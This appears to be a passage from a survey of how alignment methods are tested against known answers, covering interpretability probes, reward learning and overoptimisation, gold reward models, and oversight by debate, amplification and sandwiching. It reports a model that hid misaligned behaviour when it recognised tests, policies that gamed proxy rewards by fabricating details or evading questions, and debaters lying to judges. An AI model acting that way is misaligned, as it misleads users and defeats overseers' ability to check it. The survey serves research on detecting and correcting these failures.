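Two recent studies apply the hidden-state test to language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking text. A model that saw only the text formed a noisy version of the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. A linear map from one of the model's layers explained 49% of the variance in the ideal probabilities and identified the current state 57.7% of the time. The ideal observer, which also had access to the system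 that generated the text, identified it 76.2% of the time.

A model can predict fairly well without tracking beliefs, by relying on the last few letters. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore compares language models with the best predictors that see only a fixed number of recent letters. The comparison matters because belief states and recent letters are correlated, so a linear map might recover one from a model that tracks only the other. Even a good match shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the activations and check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

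### Full understanding or useful results

Researchers disagree about whether small networks like these deserve much effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Progress had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long reasoning and many steps. The team now chooses tasks that have measurable outcomes and bear on the safety of future AI. It considers toy models so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise, and it expects a stronger justification for projects that use them.

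The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what the model was doing.

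Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a method people don't understand may stop working on future models without warning, and that external behaviour may not reveal whether a model is scheming. He also argues that ambitious work has measurable goals, since every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests and has plenty of room to improve. His team has trained new models with sparse connections, in which about half a dozen units and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour. An earlier circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each.

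One person who replied to Gao said that humans can't fully understand a model, because they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it. The Alignment Research Center's approach partly avoids this objection, because the center wants an algorithm that finds explanations and turns them into estimates without anyone having to understand the explanations. The center accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

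The center argues that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so fully understanding the small networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding the large ones. This is persuasive for methods meant to explain any network, but less so as a claim about difficulty, because small networks are not always easier to analyse. The center's own method for random networks gains its advantage over sampling as layers get wider, and the 432-parameter network has only 16 hidden units. AlgZoo also doesn't count against the pragmatic approach, whose proponents never promised a complete explanation.

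In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

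## Reward learning tested against a known reward

In the control problems and small tables described earlier, the designer supplied the reward. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers of language models use people's choices to learn a reward. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

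If the finished model gives bad answers, the fault may lie in the comparisons, the reward model or the later training, and nobody has the true reward to check them against. Researchers therefore test the procedure with a reward they chose themselves. A program makes the comparisons using that reward, and the learner sees only the program's choices.

### What comparisons can reveal

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ has a reward $r(y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

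$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}} .$$

When two options have equal rewards, each is chosen 50% of the time. The option with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. Training adjusts the estimated rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With unlimited comparisons, the choice frequencies determine the difference in reward exactly, because it equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing the higher-reward option.

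If three answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the first beats the second 62% of the time and the third 73% of the time. Rewards of 11, 10.5 and 10 give the same percentages, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of rewards. This ambiguity is harmless because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answer is best.

A labeller who never makes mistakes reveals less about the rewards than one who sometimes does, because noiseless comparisons show only the order of the rewards, as in the theoretical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For example, if three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the labeller makes the same choices as if the rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0. The difference matters when choosing between the second answer and a coin flip between the other two. The coin flip is worth 0.5 on average,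 so it is much worse than the second answer if that answer's reward is 0.9, but just as good if it is 0.5.

Tasks with several steps allow further changes to the reward. If we assign each state a number $\Phi$ and add $\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$ to the reward at each step, the additions cancel over a whole episode, except for the first and last states. When all episodes share one starting state and one final state, this changes neither the best policy nor any comparison between whole episodes, although the individual rewards may look completely different.

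Testing whether a method has "recovered the reward" requires a distance measure that is unaffected by harmless differences between the learned and true rewards. The correlation between the two, for example, doesn't change when either is shifted or rescaled. Another option is to train a policy on the learned reward and calculate its regret under the true one. Regret measures what users care about, but a bad result may be due to the policy training rather than the learned reward.

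### DERAIL

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from comparisons or demonstrations. Each task isolates one ability or one common fault, much like the experiments in bsuite:

| Task | What the learner has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a slow, safe route instead of a shortcut with a 50% chance of a reward of −100 | Handling chance |
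| EarlyTerm | Prolong an episode if each step earns +1, end it if each step earns −1 | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| NoisyObs | Find the centre of a grid despite 20 irrelevant random inputs | Ignoring noise |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a randomly chosen curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Say which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Many inputs |
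| InitShift | Start from a state the expert never visited | Changed conditions |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal on a large grid | Unseen states |
| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping them | Learning a procedure |

The experimenters scored each learned policy by its true reward, on a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the optimum, and averaged the scores over 15 random seeds. They tested behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions, and several methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which look for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. GAIL and AIRL work similarly, by training a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. One algorithm, DRLHP, learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A program used the true reward to compare short stretches of DRLHP's behaviour.

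Some failures were due to an algorithm's assumptions. An older form of inverse reinforcement learning did badly on RiskyPath because it assumes that the expert can choose any outcome, including a lucky one. A later version that accounts for chance did well. Other failures came from the code. Two implementations of GAIL prolonged episodes and a third tended to end them early, whether or not this was right. Each would have scored almost perfectly if tested only on the version of EarlyTerm that suited its bias.

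EarlyTerm also shows that adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. Its two versions differ only in whether every step earns +1 or −1, yet their best policies are opposite. DRLHP compared stretches of equal length, which always had equal total reward, so the comparisons contained no information about which version it was training on. It kept its random initial reward throughout training, and its results ranged from random to expert level depending on the seed.

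The demonstrations in InitShift were uninformative. The expert always walks to the best end point, but the learner starts on a different branch and must choose between two end points that the expert never visited. Only DRLHP succeeded, because it could compare the two. Several methods did worse than random. The expert always took the same action in the demonstrations, so these methods learned to reward that action, which was wrong from the new starting point.

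DRLHP did worse than the demonstration methods on Branching, and its results on other tasks varied greatly between seeds. Freire and colleagues suspected that its design is flawed because the behaviour it compares comes from the policy it is training. When the policy first reaches a very good state, the reward model has not been trained on that state, so its score there is arbitrary and probably lower than its score for a fairly good state it has been trained on. Training then steers the policy away from the new state, and the reward model never receives the comparisons that would correct it.

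The researchers tried three remedies, all of which improved results on Branching. Training the policy more slowly helped only a little. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour helped more but led to poor results on Parabola and ProcGoal, perhaps because the learner explored too much. Taking 10% of actions at random when collecting comparisons was the most reliable remedy, with results similar to or better than the original's on every task. These experiments support the diagnosis, although the researchers mostly used default settings, and better ones might have reduced the problem. The program that made the comparisons never made a mistake, so the tasks don't test how the algorithms would cope with inconsistent people.

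### When more comparisons do not help

RLHF for language models has a related flaw. Developers usually collect comparisons of the original model's answers, then keep the reward model fixed while training moves the policy away from that original model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that even unlimited comparisons may not fix this. If the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere, training makes it as accurate as possible on the original answers, even if that makes it less accurate on others.

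They demonstrated this on a problem where an action is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface over it. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units. It ranked pairs of points from the original policy accurately, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to produce. Doing this twice brought the policy close to the optimum without any new comparisons.

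Their method also worked on language models, but the toy problem explains only part of that success. To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $10^{40}$ times as likely would then count only about 1.1 times as much. They also let the policy move further by penalising its distance from the previous stage instead of from the original model. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, and changing the penalty alone raised it to 67.5%.

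### An example with three outputs

We can calculate the whole effect by hand for a model with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Original probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward, called the proxy reward, is right about the common outputs and badly wrong about the rare one. RLHF usually maximises the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the outputs of $\pi$. The best policy is

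$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,\text{proxy}(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula shows that the objective for any policy equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is smallest when the two are the same.

| $\beta$ | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward after training on the true reward |
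|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.070 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 1.642 | 0.317 | 0.940 |

Weak optimisation of the proxy reward improves the policy, mostly by moving probability from B to A. Stronger optimisation moves probability to C, and the true reward falls sharply while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. As $1/\beta$ increases, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current policy. This covariance is positive at first, reaches zero near $\beta = 1.05$, where the true reward peaks, and is negative from then on.

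The usual accuracy test would have missed the danger, because the proxy correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the original policy. When the pairs come from the policy trained at $\beta = 0.25$, it ranks only 5% correctly. The correlation between the proxy and the known reward is 0.53 if outputs are weighted by their original probabilities and −0.65 if they are weighted equally. A distance between rewards therefore means little unless we know which outputs it covers and how it weights them.

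A formula of this kind can also expose faults in an algorithm. Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a problem with four actions to study the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. This penalty approximates the true KL penalty using the original outputs. For large $\beta$ it pushed the model in nearly the same direction as the true penalty, but for small $\beta$ it could push the opposite way. Weighting the outputs by how likely the current model was to produce them removed most of the discrepancy.

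For a language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that this makes exact sampling from the best policy computationally prohibitive. They still had an exact true reward to test against, because they invented one for 60,000 real responses to one prompt. It equalled the proxy for most responses but fell as the proxy rose among the highest-scoring ones. When only the top 5% were affected, choosing among good responses with a well-tuned amount of randomness got about 10% more true reward than always taking the top scorer from 50 samples. The experimenters put the error among the responses that strong selection favors, so the test can't show how often real reward models have errors there.

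### Gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the gold score. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores does not change how it ranks answers, so they shifted each model's scores to average zero on the original language model's answers.

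They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The other method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

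The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$.

A simple calculation explains why the curves use the square root of the KL divergence, $d$. If the true scores of random answers follow a bell curve, the best of $n$ exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations, and the KL divergence is close to $\log n$. A perfect reward model would therefore give a gain roughly proportional to $d$.

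The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the curve is more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but overoptimised about as much.

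Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high proxy score always raises the true reward on average, but by less than it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data, as with output C. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

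The reinforcement learning curve also fits results from direct alignment algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4-judged win rates instead of gold scores and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-$n$ curve, fit about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

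Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, $M$. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a solvable model in which the rewards of all possible responses are independent and follow a bell curve. The comparisons mention at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ suit any given prompt. No policy can expect to beat the average by more than the best of those responses does, or by more than its KL divergence $K$ allows:

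$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. They tested the predicted dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy reached rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows very slowly. It goes from 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. This formula fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from $\log M$.

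The model predicts how much a policy can gain, but not the decline in true reward as the proxy is optimised harder. To show that the bound is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues used a proxy that equals the exact expected reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never reduces the expected true reward. The decline must therefore come from how real reward models generalise, which the model leaves out.

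### Unbacked reward in a 2026 study

Two proxies can be equally accurate and still teach a policy different faults. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, showed this in October 2026 with small models from three families: Qwen, Llama and OLMo. They trained proxies from all three on the same comparisons and gave the stronger Qwen proxy less data, so that it was about as accurate as the others, at roughly 80%. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models. The researchers put all scores on a common scale and measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not support:

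$$\text{unbacked share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}} .$$

The reinforcement learning runs covered Qwen and Llama policies, each trained against a Qwen or a Llama proxy. At the end of training, the unbacked share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. The researchers attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting model, which had less real quality to gain from training.

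Unlike in the three-output example, the gold score mostly levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which most of the runs by Gao and colleagues did not use. The evidence for this explanation is thin. In a single exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067, within the range of the main runs.

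To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers asked ordinary factual questions and also asked about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. An honest answer to the second kind would admit that the model can't verify the item. The table gives the shares of responses:

| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent items |
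|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | untrained | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | untrained | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered almost everything and invented details nearly every time. Most of this fabrication predated the training, especially in the Llama model. Training against the Llama proxy changed the policies' behavior more. They typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one, so they fabricated less but became nearly useless for factual questions.

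These habits match what each proxy scored highly. On answers from the untrained models, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. After training, the Llama proxy scored the Qwen policies' evasive answers higher than their fabricated ones. Neither proxy penalised or much rewarded agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and this habit did not grow. Formatting was another source of unbacked reward. Stripping headings, lists and similar features from the answers of the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy removed 35% of its unbacked gain.

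With the best of 64 answers, training proxies on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 reduced the average unbacked share from 42% to 17%.

### How far to trust a gold model

A gold model is itself a reward model trained on limited data, so it makes errors too. Nguyen and colleagues trained one on human preferences, and it agreed with people on 75.2% of the validation pairs. Some of the disagreements arise because people are inconsistent, not because the model is wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the true reward would predict only 73% of the choices if the rewards in every pair differed by 1. The larger worry is that agreement is measured on ordinary answers, while optimisation produces unusual ones, on which the gold model may be less accurate.

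Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy are the most damaging, because the experiment can't detect them. Suppose the experimenter in the three-output example uses a gold model that gives C a score of 1, an error half as large as the proxy's. As $\beta$ falls to 0.25, the gold score rises steadily from 0.755 to 0.980 while the true reward drops from 0.735 to 0.317. The experimenter would calculate an unbacked share of 74% and conclude that the policy had improved. Calculated with the true reward, the share is 148%, which means the policy got worse.

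Gao and colleagues acknowledged that reward models may be substantially correlated. They also noted that what people label as good can differ from what they want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, for example, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. A gold model trained on such labels would give this behavior a high score.

This objection applies to the two gold models used by Wang and colleagues. Both belong to the Skywork series and are built on larger models from the same families, Qwen and Llama, as the proxies in the reinforcement learning runs. Their scores have a correlation of 0.925, which could mean that both are accurate or that both make the same mistakes. Two judges from an unrelated family, Gemma, agreed with the gold score on 85% and 86% of test pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided. This makes a fault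 specific to Qwen or Llama less likely, but none of these checks would detect a mistake common to most language models. If the gold models share errors with the proxies, the true unbacked share is above 41–66%. If they make other errors, such as overlooking real improvements, it could be lower.

The results on fabrication are more reliable. The items do not exist, so invented details about them are wrong however a gold model scores them. A Gemma judge still had to classify the responses, but a manual check of 50 labels found only one borderline case. Tests of weaker judges also use withheld answers, so that correctness does not depend on a judge's opinion.

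The main defence of gold models is that they allow controlled comparisons. Researchers can label as many answers as they like, change one thing at a time and score every method against the same standard. Wang and colleagues could therefore test what happens when the gold model occasionally checks an answer during training and fines the policy for unbacked reward. They kept the average fine constant and varied how often the checks took place. The gold score had now become part of the training, so they used the Gemma judges to compare the results with the original model's answers:

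| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 66.6% |
| Checks on 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Checks on 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Gold score for every answer | 75.7% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Two common remedies for overoptimisation did worse than doing nothing. An experiment on this scale with human labellers would be very expensive.

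A gold model can be used for such comparisons even if it sometimes disagrees with people, as long as its errors don't favour one method over another. That condition seems to hold for some methods but not others. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold model with GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and evaluation, their method still beat ordinary RLHF, by 70.4% to 57.0%. Nguyen and colleagues compared five direct alignment algorithms on a dialogue task, using a trained reward model and GPT-4 as separate judges. The researchers' own method ranked first under both judges, but a method that penalises long answers ranked second under the reward model, with a win rate of 84%, and last under GPT-4, with 58%.

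## Oversight methods tested on solved games and withheld answers

A labeller can reward good answers only if they can recognise them. In scalable oversight methods, a weaker judge, such as a person or a small model, supervises a more capable system. Developers want these methods for questions the judge can't settle alone, such as whether a long program is safe. But somebody has to check the judge's verdicts to find out whether a method works.

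Researchers test an oversight method by choosing questions with known answers, withholding the answers from the judge, and measuring how often the judge is right with and without the method. The answers come from a calculation, a text or an answer key, rather than from a trained model such as a gold reward model.

### Counting to 21

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They wanted to predict each side's skill from its general ability, and first tried their formula on Counting-to-21, a solved game that is a simple form of Nim. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and whoever says "21" wins.

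The game can be solved by working backwards. A player who says 16 will win, because the opponent has to say 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of these. In the same way, saying 11 guarantees 16, saying 6 guarantees 11, and saying 1 guarantees 6. The first player can therefore always win by saying 1 and then adding $5 - x$ whenever the opponent adds $x$.

Engels and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play the game, then ran the programs against each other. They rated the programs with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player rated $D$ points above an opponent wins with probability

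$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

or 91% for a lead of 400 points. Their measure of general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They predicted that skill would be flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once models found the perfect strategy. The results followed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

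The game's results therefore support the predicted curve, at least for one simple contest. They aren't evidence about oversight, because neither player has to judge an answer or detect a lie.

### Two early experiments

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, argued that a judge can settle a long calculation by checking a single disputed step. Suppose one debater claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The opponent asks for separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of the claimed counts must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count to split again. After at most seven splits, the first debater has to make a false claim about one number, for example that 91 is prime. The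 judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and that 91 is 7 × 13.

This argument assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six bright pixels of each picture, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, two programs saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels before the judge chose between the two digits. The honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies to win. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

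The honest program's success depended heavily on the liar having to commit to one digit. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Many of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

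Random pixels are a weak baseline. The experiment didn't test one program, with no opponent, choosing all the pixels to support its own answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

In iterated amplification, an expert who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, a model answers those, and the expert combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it to help with harder questions. For example, suppose a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after eight applications of the rule. The expert can ask where the item ends up after four applications, and then where four more lead from there.

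*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Ordinary algorithms solve all five, and OpenAI described these as solutions "which we pretend we don't know". A short program acted as the expert. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification used the expert program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

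The expert program always split questions correctly, so the experiment can't show whether people could do the same for a question such as which of two transit systems a city should build. Mistakes could also accumulate. Six rounds of splitting every question in two produce 64 small questions. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 64 will be right only about 53% of the time.

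### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test that researchers now call sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the results.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. The MMLU questions came largely from practice exams. The QuALITY questions were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

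| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together clearly did better than either alone, but the test was easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without help. The answer keys also showed that participants were overconfident. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

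Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the entire gain. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options otherwise, they would score 57.2% alone, as they did. If they replaced their guesses with the model's answers, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. This strategy requires no ability to spot the model's errors, and it no longer beats the model alone once the model can correctly answer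 every question the participant can.

Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people to answer questions that required specialist knowledge. Anyone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

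Researchers still use sandwiching for tasks without an answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a 2026 paper on software development, non-experts direct a model, and experts evaluate how closely the result matches what the non-experts wanted.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

QuALITY also became the standard test for debate. Two debaters read a story and defend different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story picks an answer. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases.

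The first experiments, in 2022, found no benefit. The debates had only one or two turns, and judges could briefly read parts of the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from judges and found a benefit. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the 2023 study credited this to hiding the story completely, longer debates and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

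With AI debaters, judges' accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. Better debaters seem to help, since in experiments that Khan and colleagues published in 2024, judges became more accurate as debaters got stronger, but less accurate as consultants got stronger.

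Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater may win often without being more persuasive. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) therefore has each debater argue both sides, and measures the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model.

Hiding a text from the judge only partly substitutes for a difference in ability. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their digit experiment replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", and hiding a text does the same. A judge who hasn't read a story would understand the decisive sentence if a debater quoted it, but a less capable judge may have all the evidence and still not see why an argument fails.

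### Debates before a less capable judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave the judge all the information the debaters had. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, which the researchers could check using test cases for the programs and hidden solutions for the puzzles. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

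The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score averages F1 for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
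| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. When debate helped, most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

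Debate did not always succeed when the debater was stronger than the judge. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three successful pairs, but not in the other two. The judges in those two pairs also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own check in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Across the five pairs, the critic was more accurate than the judge in exactly those where the judge did not reduce its own checking, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two conditions. Comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's before using debate also requires an answer key, which is missing where oversight matters most.

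The debates sometimes exposed faults in the answer key. In BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, they revealed tests that didn't match the written task, and the researchers produced a corrected version.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

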